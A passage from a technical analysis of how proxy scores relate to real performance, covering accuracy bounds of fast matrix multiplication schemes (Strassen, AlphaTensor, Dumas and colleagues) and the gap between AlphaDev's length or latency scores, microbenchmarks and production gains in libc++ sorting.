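| 0 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1 |
| 1 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 9 |
| 3 | 4.7 × 10⁸ | 28 |
| 12 (down to single numbers) | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 52 million |

In double precision, three levels of recursion give an error bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ times ‖A‖·‖B‖, which is small enough for many uses, while full recursion gives about 0.1 times ‖A‖·‖B‖. Ballard and colleagues stress that practical programs use only a few levels. The bounds describe the worst case, in which rounding errors reinforce each other, and the errors in their experiments were well below these bounds.

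### Schemes with the same count and different accuracy

To see how much accuracy varies when the number of multiplications is fixed, Ballard and colleagues searched for schemes that multiply a 4×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix with 20 multiplications instead of the usual 24. They found 479 schemes, with 208 different combinations of Q, E and the number of nonzero coefficients, which affects how many additions a scheme needs.

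The fewest nonzero coefficients in any scheme was 130, the lowest Q was 12 and the lowest E was 32. No scheme achieved more than one of these minimums, but the three schemes that each achieved one were close to one another. The scheme with 130 nonzeros had Q = 14 and E = 34. Ballard and colleagues also found that schemes with fewer nonzeros tend to have lower Q and E, so searching for schemes with fewer additions will often also improve accuracy.

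They tested these three schemes and a much worse one, with Q = 26 and E = 132, on 100 pairs of random matrices, using up to six levels. They measured the errors against a product calculated in quadruple precision. Errors grew with the number of levels, and the scheme with E = 132 was clearly the least accurate, as the bound suggests. But the bound did not always rank the better schemes correctly. With random entries between 0 and 1, the scheme with Q = 13 and E = 32 had larger errors than the one with Q = 14 and E = 34. With entries between −1 and 1, the three better schemes were almost equally accurate. Q and E can be calculated exactly for any scheme, but they are still proxies for its accuracy.

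Reducing multiplications further can make E much larger. Smirnov's scheme for multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix has E = 428 in the best version that Ballard and colleagues knew. One level of it uses 74% of the usual multiplications and raises the error bound for large matrices by a factor of about 48, while two levels of Strassen's scheme use 77% and raise it by a factor of 9.

### AlphaTensor's schemes

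Fawzi and colleagues list numerical stability among the metrics they did not consider, though it partly motivated one design choice. AlphaTensor played many of its games in altered coordinates, and the team allowed only coordinate changes that kept the coefficients as integers when converted back.

In the supplement to their paper, Fawzi and colleagues report the accuracy of the 4×4 schemes with 49 multiplications, with Q ranging from 23 to 39 and E from 136 to 1,046. Strassen's method applied twice has Q = 24 and E = 12² = 144. One of AlphaTensor's schemes had Q = 23 and E = 136, so it beat two-level Strassen on both measures even though the reward never included stability.

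The best scheme's E is about 6% lower than Strassen's and the worst scheme's is more than seven times Strassen's, yet all of these schemes earned the same standard reward. The supplement gives only ranges, so it is unclear whether schemes with a lower E than Strassen's were common or rare among the more than 50,000 that AlphaTensor found.

There was also an older way to get a lower E with 49 multiplications. Strassen's totals are 12 for the diagonal entries and 4 for the others, and applying the scheme twice in the same way puts the large totals on top of each other. Ballard and colleagues describe a remedy due to Paolo D'Alberto (2014). In three of the seven block products, the program swaps the left and right halves of the second matrix, applies Strassen's scheme, and swaps the halves of the result back. The large totals from those three products then land on different entries from the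 large totals of the other four. For the worst entry of the top-left block, the calculation becomes

4·4 + 2·4 + 2·12 + 4·12 = 96

instead of 144. This is well below AlphaTensor's best value of 136, and the swaps need no extra arithmetic.

The supplement's third measure is a growth factor, which ranges from 220.14 to 547.26 in the passage quoted by Brown (2022). One common definition multiplies the Euclidean lengths of u, v and w (the square root of the sum of each vector's squared coefficients) for each product, then adds up the results. On this definition, Strassen's scheme has a growth factor of 12 + 2√2, or about 14.8, and applying the scheme twice squares this to about 219.9. If Fawzi and colleagues used the same definition, two-level Strassen is very slightly better on this measure than every scheme AlphaTensor found, although one of those schemes beats it on Q and E. Whether AlphaTensor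 found a more stable scheme than Strassen's would then depend on the choice of measure.

### Improving accuracy without more multiplications

A search does not have to stumble on an accurate scheme, because any known scheme belongs to a large family of equivalent ones. Take three invertible matrices X, Y and Z. Then

AB = X⁻¹·[(XAY⁻¹)(YBZ⁻¹)]·Z,

since Y⁻¹ and Y cancel in the middle, and the outer factors remove X and Z⁻¹. If a scheme can multiply the two matrices inside the square brackets, it can also multiply A and B. The changes of coordinates only affect which sums the scheme forms before and after its multiplications, so they can be built into u, v and w. The new scheme has the same number of multiplications and passes the same exact check, but its coefficients, additions and rounding errors can all be different.

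For 2×2 matrices, every scheme with seven multiplications belongs to one such family. That family includes Winograd's variant, which uses three fewer additions than Strassen's scheme but has a higher E, 18 instead of 12. A search that broke the tie between these two schemes by counting additions would choose Winograd's, which has the worse bound.

Dumas and colleagues use growth factors to choose within these families. They began with seven-multiplication schemes in 2024 and have since turned to the 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications. In July 2026 they first looked for the version in its family with the smallest sum of Euclidean lengths. This sum varies smoothly with X, Y and Z, so it is easier to minimize than E, which involves absolute values and a maximum. The minimum for that family is about 155, down from about 210 for their 2025 version.

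Many versions share this minimum, because rotations and reflections do not change the length of a vector. Dumas and colleagues therefore used a random walk through reflections to find versions with more zero coefficients. This reduced the number of additions without losing the gain in accuracy.

The table compares the result with other schemes. The Euclidean growth factor here is calculated like E, for the worst output entry, but uses the lengths of u and v instead of their sums of absolute values. The exponents show how fast the corresponding error bounds grow with matrix size under full recursion, ignoring logarithmic factors, which makes 2×2 and 4×4 schemes comparable.

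| Scheme | Multiplications | E | Exponent from E | Euclidean growth factor | Exponent from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 2×2 | 7 | 18 | 4.170 | 8 | 3 |
| Strassen, 2×2 | 7 | 12 | 3.585 | 6.829 | 2.772 |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2×2, 2024 | 7 | 17.48 | 4.128 | 5.966 | 2.577 |
| Dumas and colleagues, 4×4, 2025 | 48 | 288 | 4.085 | 38.163 | 2.628 |
| Dumas and colleagues, 4×4, July 2026 | 48 | 148 | 3.605 | 25.456 | 2.335 |

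The two columns of exponents use different measures of the input matrices' size, so exponents can be compared only within a column. Strassen's scheme still ranks first under E, just ahead of the new 48-multiplication version, but the new version ranks first by a clear margin under the Euclidean measure.

Dumas and colleagues then ran the schemes on random matrices with normally distributed entries and recorded the largest error in any entry. The new version was almost always the most accurate, and the overall ranking followed the Euclidean measure, not E. This is good evidence for matrices of that kind, but weaker evidence for matrices whose entries differ greatly in size, which caused the trouble in the example with 10¹⁷.

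The extra accuracy requires more additions. The July 2026 program needs 284 operations besides its 48 multiplications, 80 more than the October 2026 program, and the constant in its leading term is 9.875, compared with 7.375 for the October program.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

Defenders of fast multiplication can cite a 2007 proof by James Demmel, Ioana Dumitriu, Olga Holtz and Robert Kleinberg that all fast matrix multiplication algorithms are norm-wise stable. The function f in the error bound may be large, but it is always a polynomial in the size of the matrix. Ballard and colleagues built their bound on this work.

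A polynomial error bound means that the number of digits at risk grows only with the logarithm of the matrix size. Under full recursion with Strassen's scheme, doubling the size multiplies the bound by a little over 12, which puts slightly more than one additional decimal digit at risk. A program can compensate by calculating with more digits, and the number of extra digits grows slowly enough that the running-time exponent stays the same, so rounding does not undo the theoretical gain.

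The theorem is also useful to people who measure error relative to the largest numbers in the problem, or whose matrices have entries of similar size. When Ballard and colleagues applied up to six levels of Strassen's scheme to 2,000×2,000 matrices with random entries between 0 and 1, even the relative errors of individual entries stayed small. A program that stops after two or three levels may lose about a digit of accuracy, which these users don't need.

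It is less helpful to someone who needs the small entries to be accurate, for example because one column of a matrix records common events and another records very rare ones. Rescaling the matrices first can help. Outside scaling divides each row of A and each column of B by its largest entry, then undoes the scaling in the product. Inside scaling balances each column of A against the row of B that it multiplies. On matrices that Ballard and colleagues designed to be difficult, the right combination of the two reduced the relative error by several orders of magnitude.

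Scaling takes time, though. On one core of a 2013-era Intel processor, one level of Strassen's scheme became faster than the usual method at a matrix size of about 2,500. With two steps of scaling, it became faster only at about 3,500.

For some matrices, every scaling method that Ballard and colleagues tried fails. In their example, A and B are both the 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and a small number z elsewhere. The largest entry in every row and column is already 1, so scaling changes nothing. With z = 10⁻¹⁷, Strassen's scheme returns 0 for both off-diagonal entries of the product, each of which should be 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The usual method computes them correctly, so a user who needs these entries would have to use that method or calculate with more digits.

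## Program length and measured latency in AlphaDev

A processor runs a program as a list of simple instructions, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. *Superoptimization* is the search for the shortest or fastest list that computes a given function. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduced the idea with a program that tries every list of instructions up to a given length and keeps those that pass a set of tests.

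Cox (2008), in a blog post also called *Superoptimizer*, reproduces one of Massalin's results, a three-instruction program that finds the sign of a number x. The first instruction sets another number, d, to −1 if x is negative and to 0 otherwise. The second negates x and, as a side effect, sets a one-bit "carry flag" to 0 if x was zero and to 1 otherwise. The third replaces d with d + d + carry. A negative x gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0, and a positive x gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

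In a newsgroup post, Randy Hyde objected that the shortest program is not always the fastest. He also pointed out that finding those three instructions had taken 40 hours.

Later systems replaced the exhaustive search with random edits. The best known is STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012). It edits a program at random and tends to keep edits that lower a cost function. In *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016), Bunel and colleagues write this function as a weighted sum of two terms, one for wrong outputs and one for running time. A formal validator can calculate the first term exactly. The second can be a measured running time or an estimate that adds up the typical delay of each instruction.

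### The assembly game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned this kind of search into a single-player game for AlphaDev. Each move adds one instruction to the end of a routine. The main instructions are copy, compare and conditional move. A comparison records its result in a flag, and a conditional move copies a number only if the flag has a certain value. After each move, the game runs the routine on test inputs and rewards correct outputs.

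For a routine that sorts three numbers, the tests cover all 13 possible orderings, including ties. A routine that only compares and copies numbers treats 5, 2, 9 the same as 50, 20, 90, so passing these 13 tests proves that it sorts any three numbers. But the number of orderings grows quickly, to 541 for five numbers and 47,293 for seven.

A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of steps that each put two numbers in order. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts any input, so a network for seven numbers needs only 2⁷ = 128 tests. This well-known shortcut is unsafe for AlphaDev's instructions, because a conditional move can copy numbers other than the two that the routine just compared. Mankowitz and colleagues give an example in their supplement of a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. For larger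 sorts, they therefore restricted where conditional moves could appear and proved that the shortcut works under this restriction. They acknowledge that the restriction might exclude some of the best routines.

The speed term in the reward is either a penalty for each instruction or the routine's measured latency (how long it takes to run). Measuring latency is slow, so AlphaDev trains a neural network to predict it and measures fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generates, or fewer than about 240 in a search of at most 12 million. Mankowitz and colleagues also built a version of AlphaDev that used STOKE's random edits and searched up to 31 trillion programs. Timing the program after each edit would have made that search too slow, so this version scored length and timed the correct programs only at the end.

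### Where length stops tracking latency

Length is a reasonable proxy for latency when a routine has no branches (points where the program jumps to different instructions depending on the data), because every instruction then runs every time. Using programs from the random-edit search, Mankowitz and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 between length and latency for routines that sort exactly three, four, five, six or seven numbers.

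The variable sorts accept inputs of different lengths, so they need branches. VarSort5, for example, sorts one to five numbers. The correlation between program length and measured latency was 0.65 for VarSort3, −0.02 for VarSort4 and −0.68 for VarSort5, where longer programs tended to be faster.

The human-written VarSort5 shows why a program can be shorter without being faster. It checks the length of the input and then runs the sorting network for that length. The networks for three, four and five numbers have 18, 28 and 46 instructions, or 92 in total, but sorting three numbers uses only the network with 18. Sharing code between the networks makes the program shorter without necessarily reducing the work for any input. Sharing can also add branches, and a processor loses time when it mispredicts a branch.

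Mankowitz and colleagues say that program length is "only a proxy" for performance, and they ran separate searches that scored latency. The table gives both sets of results. VarInt decodes whole numbers in a Google data format, and the last row is a problem from a programming competition.

| Routine | Length, human | Length, AlphaDev scoring length | Latency, human | Latency, AlphaDev scoring latency | Time saved |
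|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | – | – | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | – | – | – |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 295,358 | 97,184 | 67% |
| Competition problem | – | – | 86,056 | 75,973 | 12% |

The two AlphaDev results in the VarSort5 row describe different programs. A search that scored programs on length found one with 63 instructions, 45% fewer than the human benchmark. A search that scored them on latency found one with a latency of 312,079, about 6% lower than the benchmark's. The table doesn't report the first program's latency or the second's length, so it doesn't show that either is both shorter and faster than the benchmark.

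In the competition problem, program length and measured latency would have ranked the two programs in opposite orders. AlphaDev's program is faster but has 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human one, because it replaces slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

The large gain on VarInt also comes with a weaker guarantee of correctness, because the VarInt test used 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases and, unlike the sorting tests, was not exhaustive.

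### What the latency score measures

Measured latency is much closer than program length to what users want, but it is still a proxy. For each measurement, a benchmarking service ran the routine on 10,000 random inputs and read a processor counter that tracks clock cycles while the core is active. The service collected 1,000 measurements, spread over ten machines during training and 100 machines for the final comparison. The latency is the fifth percentile of these measurements.

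Mankowitz and colleagues chose a low percentile because they assumed that most noise can only make a routine look slower. Their examples are cache misses, when the processor waits for data from slower memory, and pre-emption, when the operating system pauses the routine to run something else. A low percentile mostly excludes these delays, which an average would include.

The percentile is taken over batches of 10,000 inputs, not individual sorts. Mispredicted branches occur in every batch, so the result includes the delay they cause. Delays that affect only some batches mostly drop out. The score therefore estimates how many cycles a batch of random inputs takes under near-ideal conditions.

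Suppose routine A takes 100 units in one batch out of ten and 150 in the rest, while routine B always takes 110. The fifth percentile is 100 for A and 110 for B, so A ranks as faster even though its average is 145. This is a problem if A itself causes the slow batches, but not if other programs on the machine do. Pre-emption is usually unrelated to the routine, but cache misses sometimes result from it. A routine with more code or a large lookup table takes up more of the cache, which causes little slowdown in a benchmark that runs the same routine repeatedly but can cause more inside a larger program.

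The choice of inputs matters too. Real data is often partly sorted, which makes branches easier to predict than they are on random inputs.

For VarSort5, the 95% confidence interval for AlphaDev's routine is 311,515 to 312,787, well below the human benchmark's interval of 330,717 to 331,850, so random measurement error does not explain the difference. These intervals cover only uncertainty about the fifth percentile under the benchmark's conditions. The paper gives no units for the table, but if the numbers are cycles per batch, AlphaDev's routine saves about two cycles per sort.

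### The swap move

AlphaDev cut the sort of three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. The human version has three compare-and-swap steps, each ordering two numbers with four instructions: a copy to a spare register (a storage slot inside the processor), a comparison and two conditional moves. Three more instructions load the numbers from memory and three store them back, for a total of 3 × 4 + 6 = 18.

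Given three numbers A, B and C, the first step orders B and C so that B ≤ C. The second replaces A and C with min(A, C) and max(A, C). The third compares min(A, C) with B to find the smallest number, min(A, B, C). Because B ≤ C, this equals min(A, B), which makes one instruction unnecessary.

In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, the programmer Justine (2023) identifies that instruction as the one that begins the third step by copying min(A, C) into the register for the smallest number. Before the copy, this register still holds the original A. If B ≤ min(A, C), a conditional move then overwrites the register with B, so the copy makes no difference. Otherwise min(A, C) < B ≤ C, so min(A, C) is A, which the register already held.

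The shortcut is valid only after the first step. Without that step, the shortened code would return 3 as the smallest of A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1. Justine ran DeepMind's published fragment on its own with the input 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3, because the fragment also assumes that an earlier step has put two of the numbers in order.

The deleted instruction copies a value from one register to another, which takes very little work. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explain that modern processors do this by relabelling the registers, without using the arithmetic units. The copy still uses some instruction cache and decoding capacity.

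Ullrich and Hack also found all 5,602 of the shortest routines for sorting three numbers under their rules. Although these routines are all the same length, their times on one benchmark ranged from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. AlphaDev's routine ranked 1,494th at 6.7 milliseconds, and a handwritten routine with one more instruction took 6.6 milliseconds. So even in code without branches, length is a weak guide to speed among programs of equal or nearly equal length. The near-perfect correlation for three numbers came from programs of roughly 18 to 22 instructions, where the longer ones often only added extra copies. Mankowitz and colleagues based their contribution to a standard C++ library on a 43-instruction sort of five numbers because it led to faster C++ code than the 42-instruction one.

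The number of comparisons and swaps also failed to predict running time in an older study. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, calculated that sorting networks offer no real advantage on this count. The networks still made sorting significantly faster, because they avoid branches and let the processor carry out several instructions at once.

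### The limit of 17 instructions

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a proof that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3". They enumerated roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even though they skipped hopeless candidates. A proof by enumeration covers only programs the search could build, and the claim does not include a list of the instructions the search allowed.

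Ullrich and Hack presume that these were copies, comparisons and conditional moves, and they confirmed the result for those instructions. Their minimum for three numbers is 11 instructions because they leave out the three loads and three stores. For four numbers, they proved a minimum of 20, or 28 with loads and stores. AlphaDev's program for sorting four numbers only matched the human benchmark, but no shorter program was possible under these rules.

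Ullrich and Hack test only orderings without ties, so a routine can pass and still be wrong, although they argue that a routine that passes is correct for all inputs. Consider a routine that sorts two numbers, a and b, using a spare register s that starts at 0. It copies the smaller number to s, using one conditional move for a < b and another for a > b. It then copies a to b if a is larger, and copies s to a. This works whenever the numbers differ, but when a = b, neither of the first two moves runs, so s stays at 0 and the routine overwrites a with 0. The 5,602 routines could therefore include some that fail on ties. The minimums still hold because a shorter correct routine would have passed this test too.

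Other instructions allow shorter routines. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a 14-instruction routine that uses a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and stops if the third is at least as large as both. Otherwise, it swaps the larger of the two with the third and repeats. The processor executes 10 instructions when the loop runs once and 20 when it runs twice. For three different numbers in random order, the average is about 17, so the shorter program executes roughly as many instructions as AlphaDev's.

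Neri's second routine has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes three comparisons and combines their results into a single number, using carry-flag instructions like the one in Massalin's sign function. It then uses a 24-byte table to look up where each input belongs. The length score includes the instructions but not the table.

This routine is a weaker counterexample than it seems because it uses the carry flag, which records the result of an unsigned comparison. In such a comparison, the bits for −1 stand for 4,294,967,295, so the routine sorts −1, 0 and 1 as 0, 1, −1. AlphaDev's routine uses signed comparisons and sorts these numbers correctly. Neri's routine with the loop also handles negative numbers, so it does contradict the original claim as worded.

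Neri's fastest routine is ordinary C++ code that compiles to 18 instructions, more than AlphaDev's routine has. In his tests on two processors with two compilers, AlphaDev's routine took 7% to 29% more time. Ullrich and Hack timed the routines on their own and got the opposite result, 7.1 milliseconds for Neri's best routine and 6.7 for AlphaDev's. Small differences like these seem to depend on the processor, the compiler and the benchmark.

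Changing the type of instruction can save more. Ullrich and Hack found a routine that uses minimum and maximum instructions in place of comparisons and conditional moves. It has eight instructions, again not counting loads and stores, and took 4.57 milliseconds, compared with 5.80 for their best routine using conditional moves. On ARM processors, where an instruction can write its result without overwriting an input, Justine's version needs 13 instructions, including loads and stores.

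*Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a technical report by the software firm mimicry, claims even shorter code. It describes a nine-instruction sort of three numbers that uses a lookup table and vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. In the firm's own measurements, this sort took 13% to 41% less time than AlphaDev's on three types of processor and 9% more on a fourth, where instructions for reading part of a vector are slow. The firm's 14-instruction routine without vector instructions works only for unsigned numbers, and the version for signed numbers needs 17, the same as AlphaDev's.

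These timings warrant caution because mimicry was promoting its own technology. When Ullrich and Hack ran mimicry's code, its fastest routine for sorting three numbers took 8.0 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for AlphaDev's. For four numbers, mimicry's vector routine was the fastest they tested, taking 8.8 milliseconds compared with 10.4 for AlphaDev's.

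## From microbenchmark gains to production performance

Mankowitz and colleagues translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers (the 43-instruction version for five) into C++ and contributed them to libc++, the standard C++ library of the open-source compiler project LLVM. The library's main sorting function, std::sort, repeatedly divides an array into smaller pieces and calls these routines when a piece has exactly three, four or five elements.

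The new routines reduced sorting time by up to 70% for arrays of five elements, but by only about 1.7% for arrays of more than 250,000. Both figures come from microbenchmarks, which time one small routine run repeatedly in isolation. The paper estimates that programs call the routines trillions of times a day, but it doesn't report how much time any application saved.

### Results by processor and data type

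The paper's supplement gives results for three processors and three types of number. The table shows the change in sorting time for random data, so a negative value means faster sorting.

| Processor | Data type | 5 elements | 262,144 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integers | −70.9% | −1.0% |
| Intel Skylake | 64-bit integers | −71.0% | −1.3% |
| Intel Skylake | floating point | −71.1% | +1.2% |
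| ARMv8 | 32-bit integers | −61.0% | −1.7% |
| ARMv8 | 64-bit integers | −59.1% | −0.5% |
| ARMv8 | floating point | −59.2% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integers | −69.7% | no significant change |
| AMD Zen 2 | 64-bit integers | −73.7% | −2.8% |
| AMD Zen 2 | floating point | −78.6% | −0.8% |

For the large arrays, the nine results average about 1%, and 1.7% is near the top of the range. On Skylake, the new routines cut the time to sort five floating-point numbers by 71%, but sorting 262,144 of them took 1.2% longer. Sorting floating-point numbers on Skylake was also slightly slower at 16, 256, 1,024 and 16,384 elements, so the slowdown is probably not due to a single noisy measurement.

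LLVM's summary of the original patch describes the routines as replacements for sorting integers. The library's current code also uses them for floating-point numbers, including on Skylake.

### How much of the gain came from AlphaDev

The 70% figure compares AlphaDev's routines with libc++'s old ones, which used branches. The search used a stronger human benchmark, a sorting network without branches.

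For four elements, AlphaDev only matched the length of the standard human-designed network. The four-element routine in LLVM's library has five compare-and-swap steps, as that network does, yet it reduced sorting time by 57% to 75% in the supplement's tables. The reduction for three elements was smaller, at 49% to 67%, even though AlphaDev had found a shorter program there. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing branches, which a programmer could have done with a known network, as Codish and colleagues did in 2015. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move but did not measure their effects separately.

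### Amdahl's law

The gain shrinks on large arrays because the small routines do only a small part of the work. Suppose a routine takes a share p of a program's total time, and a new version cuts the routine's own time by a fraction r. The rest of the program still takes 1 − p, and the routine now takes p(1 − r), so the new total is

(1 − p) + p(1 − r) = 1 − pr.

If a routine takes up a fraction p of total time and its own time is cut by a fraction r, the total falls by rp, which is a form of Amdahl's law. With r = 0.7, a total saving of 1.7% would mean that p is about 2.4%, so even eliminating the routine's time entirely would save only about 2.4%.

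This estimate is only an illustration, because the 70% and the 1.7% come from different tests. The large-array result that corresponds to the 1.7% is for 32-bit integers on ARMv8, where the three routines' running times fell by 51% to 61%. With those reductions, p is between 2.8% and 3.3%.

The supplement's timings also show why p falls as arrays grow. They must be times per element, since no processor sorts 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. For 32-bit integers on Skylake, the saving is about 1 nanosecond per element at 16 elements and 0.6 at 262,144, while the total time per element rises from 10.5 to 61.4 nanoseconds. In a large array, each element is partitioned many times but sorted by a small routine only about once, so the saving per element stays roughly constant while the rest of the sorting time per element grows.

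The same calculation applies to the program that calls std::sort. If it spends 5% of its time sorting large arrays, a 1.7% saving on sorting reduces its total time by less than 0.1%. That may still be worthwhile for a library used on millions of machines, but few individual users would notice it.

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the program takes as long as before. Under that assumption, a faster routine can have a negligible effect but can't make the whole program slower. With floating-point numbers on Skylake, the whole program did get slower, so some interaction between the new routines and the surrounding code must have added more time than the routines saved. It could involve the layout of the compiled code or the prediction of later branches, but the supplement doesn't explain the slowdown.

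### What the timing loop leaves out

Code with branches runs faster on data that follow a pattern than on random data, because the processor can use the pattern to predict which way each branch will go.

This came up in the patch's review thread, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022). Nikolas Klauser wrote that the benchmarks for size four were "generally pretty bad". Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, replied that the results were very good for random data and bad only for fixed orderings. Those tests sort the same ordering over and over, which makes the branches very easy to predict, and Gelmi doubted that real data looks like that.

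The objection is fair, but random data in a loop is also an extreme case, and it favours branchless code. In a benchmark table from nilayvaish (2022), *Modify std::sort*, a later patch to the same function, the library's old code for four 32-bit integers took 5.42 nanoseconds per element on random data and 1.47 on data already in ascending order. AlphaDev's routine took 1.96 on random data on a Skylake machine, which was probably comparable because the old code took 5.43 there.

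If AlphaDev's routine takes 1.96 nanoseconds whatever the input order, the old code is faster on predictable data, where it takes 1.47 nanoseconds. If a share q of calls is predictable, the old code averages 1.47q + 5.42(1 − q) nanoseconds, which falls below 1.96 once q exceeds about 0.88. The new routine is therefore faster over a wide range of mixtures, but when most of the data is partly sorted, its advantage is much smaller than on the random benchmark.

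The benefit also depends on how long each comparison takes. The new routine for five elements always makes nine comparisons. The old one makes four to ten, with four for sorted elements and an average of about 7.7 for random data. For plain numbers, an extra comparison takes less time than a wrong branch prediction. For long strings or records with a complicated ordering rule, comparisons can take most of the sorting time, and the comparison function may contain branches of its own. The library therefore uses the branchless routines only for numbers with an ordinary "less than" or "greater than" ordering, so programs that sort other data gain nothing from them.

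A timing loop also keeps the routine's code and data in the processor's fastest memory. A program that sorts five numbers only occasionally may first have to fetch both from main memory, and one such fetch can take around 100 nanoseconds. On Skylake, AlphaDev's routine saves about 24 nanoseconds per sort of five integers. Even if it saves as much in the larger program, the percentage gain is far smaller. The absolute saving could shrink because more code takes longer to load, or grow because a branch predictor with no recent history predicts poorly, which slows the old code.

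Another reviewer, Arthur O'Dwyer, assumed that nobody cared how fast std::sort was on arrays of four or fewer elements, and was happy to give up some speed there for better performance on large arrays. AlphaDev's search had instead scored the speed of a tiny sort on its own.

### AlphaDev's networks in other sorting programs

*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) tested AlphaDev's published sorting networks inside two textbook algorithms. Merge sort repeatedly halves an array, then merges the sorted pieces. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, and repeats the process on each part. Whenever a piece matched the size of an available network, the program sorted it with that network instead of dividing it further.

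For quicksort on random arrays, using only the networks for three to five elements, or only those for six to eight, made a negligible difference. Using all six gave a speed-up of about 1.25 times at 10,000 elements, which shrank as the arrays grew. These results are broadly consistent with the small gains in the supplement, since std::sort is also based on quicksort.

Merge sort improved much more, with speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on random arrays when the program used the networks for six to eight elements. But the baseline divided arrays down to single elements, which production libraries avoid doing. According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), even the first std::sort stopped dividing below 16 elements and finished with insertion sort, a simple method that suits short arrays. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping early, and any reasonable method for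 sorting short arrays would also provide that part.

Amdahl's law supports the same conclusion. A million elements take about 20 rounds of halving, and these networks replace the last three. If every round took the same time, removing three completely would cut the running time by 15%, a speed-up of 1.18 times. A speed-up of 1.5 times is possible only if the last rounds were unusually slow in the baseline, for example because of the overhead of many function calls on tiny pieces.

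The result at 10,000 elements is harder to explain. Repeatedly halving 10,000 gives pieces of 19 or 20 elements, then 9 or 10, then 4 or 5, so the algorithm as printed never produces a piece of six, seven or eight. The networks for those sizes would never run, but Aly and colleagues report a nearly twofold speed-up. Either the tested program differs from the printed one, or something other than the networks made it faster.

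### A benchmark gain measured across Google

A human-written change to std::sort saves far more time than AlphaDev's routines because it speeds up a much larger share of the work. The patch, by nilayvaish, altered partitioning, the step that separates small elements from large ones and takes most of the time on large arrays. It records the results of comparisons as bits and moves elements afterwards, which avoids unpredictable branches. For 262,144 random 32-bit integers, it cut the time per element by 52%, from 62.6 to 30.1 nanoseconds.

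The patch was slower on many ordered inputs. Sorting an array already in ascending order took 45% longer, but the time rose only from 0.93 to 1.35 nanoseconds per element. A program would have to sort about 77 such arrays for every random array of the same size before the losses cancelled the gain. Averaging the percentage loss and gain would not account for this difference in absolute time.

*cppcon sort 2023* (2023), slides from a Google engineer's talk, reports that the new sort was up to 44% faster in benchmarks on random 64-bit integers and brought a 7–8% improvement in production. Kutenin (2024), discussing a later patch in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, recalls a 10–15% improvement across Google's machines when the company introduced the first version. Neither source explains how Google measured its production figure or why the two figures differ, but both figures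 are well below the gains on large random arrays.

One possible reason, given in the slides, is that "Most sorts are small!" In their benchmark, the new version was 11% slower at 16 elements and only 7% faster at 64. A company that mostly sorts short arrays will see results closer to these than to the 44% gain at 262,144 elements. Production data also includes strings, and string sorting improved by only about 8% at the largest size.

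Kutenin warns that "microbenchmarks can lie as the memory is hot", meaning the data is already in the cache. But he also expects them to understate some gains, since removing branches can help in practice even for arrays of a few hundred elements.

### Ties, faulty comparisons and lost optimizations

Besides improving speed, the work included fixing tests that broke when std::sort changed. When two records have equal keys, std::sort may put them in either order, and a new algorithm can change that order. Many of Google's tests compared a program's output with a saved copy and accidentally depended on the old order. According to the slides, fixing them took one year of the two-and-a-half-year project.

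Some programs also supplied comparison functions that broke the rules, for example by treating a missing value as equal to every number. With the new partitioning, such a function could make std::sort read memory outside the array. *Revert the bitset sort optimization* removed the change from version 16 of the LLVM compiler project to give its developers time to deal with this. Strictly, the users' code is at fault, but a benchmark that uses only correct comparison functions would not reveal the problem.

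A speed improvement can also disappear while the code still works correctly. In February 2023, an edit to libc++ accidentally turned off the branch-free partitioning. Kutenin traces this to a check that recognized a comparison function only when the code passed it in one particular form. The output was still sorted correctly, so ordinary correctness tests would not reveal the problem. The fast version did not return until August 2024, when a cleanup patch happened to fix the check.

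Some users then complained that their programs had become slower. Di Bella reported slowdowns of about 20% on collections of 300 elements or fewer. Kornienko reported slowdowns of 5% to 25%, depending on the platform, and speed-ups of 1.3 to 2 times for more than 5,000 elements. His team's production code sorted smaller collections, so he called the speed-ups "irrelevant to us". Kutenin replied that the largest users of floating-point sorting tended to have large arrays. LLVM's developers withdrew the patch in September and restored it in October. Klauser judged it desirable overall.

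Both sides had credible measurements, but they disagreed about which array sizes should count most. More precise timing could not have settled that. A single score for std::sort has to weight each size and data type, and any weighting favours some users over others.

### AlphaEvolve's results in use

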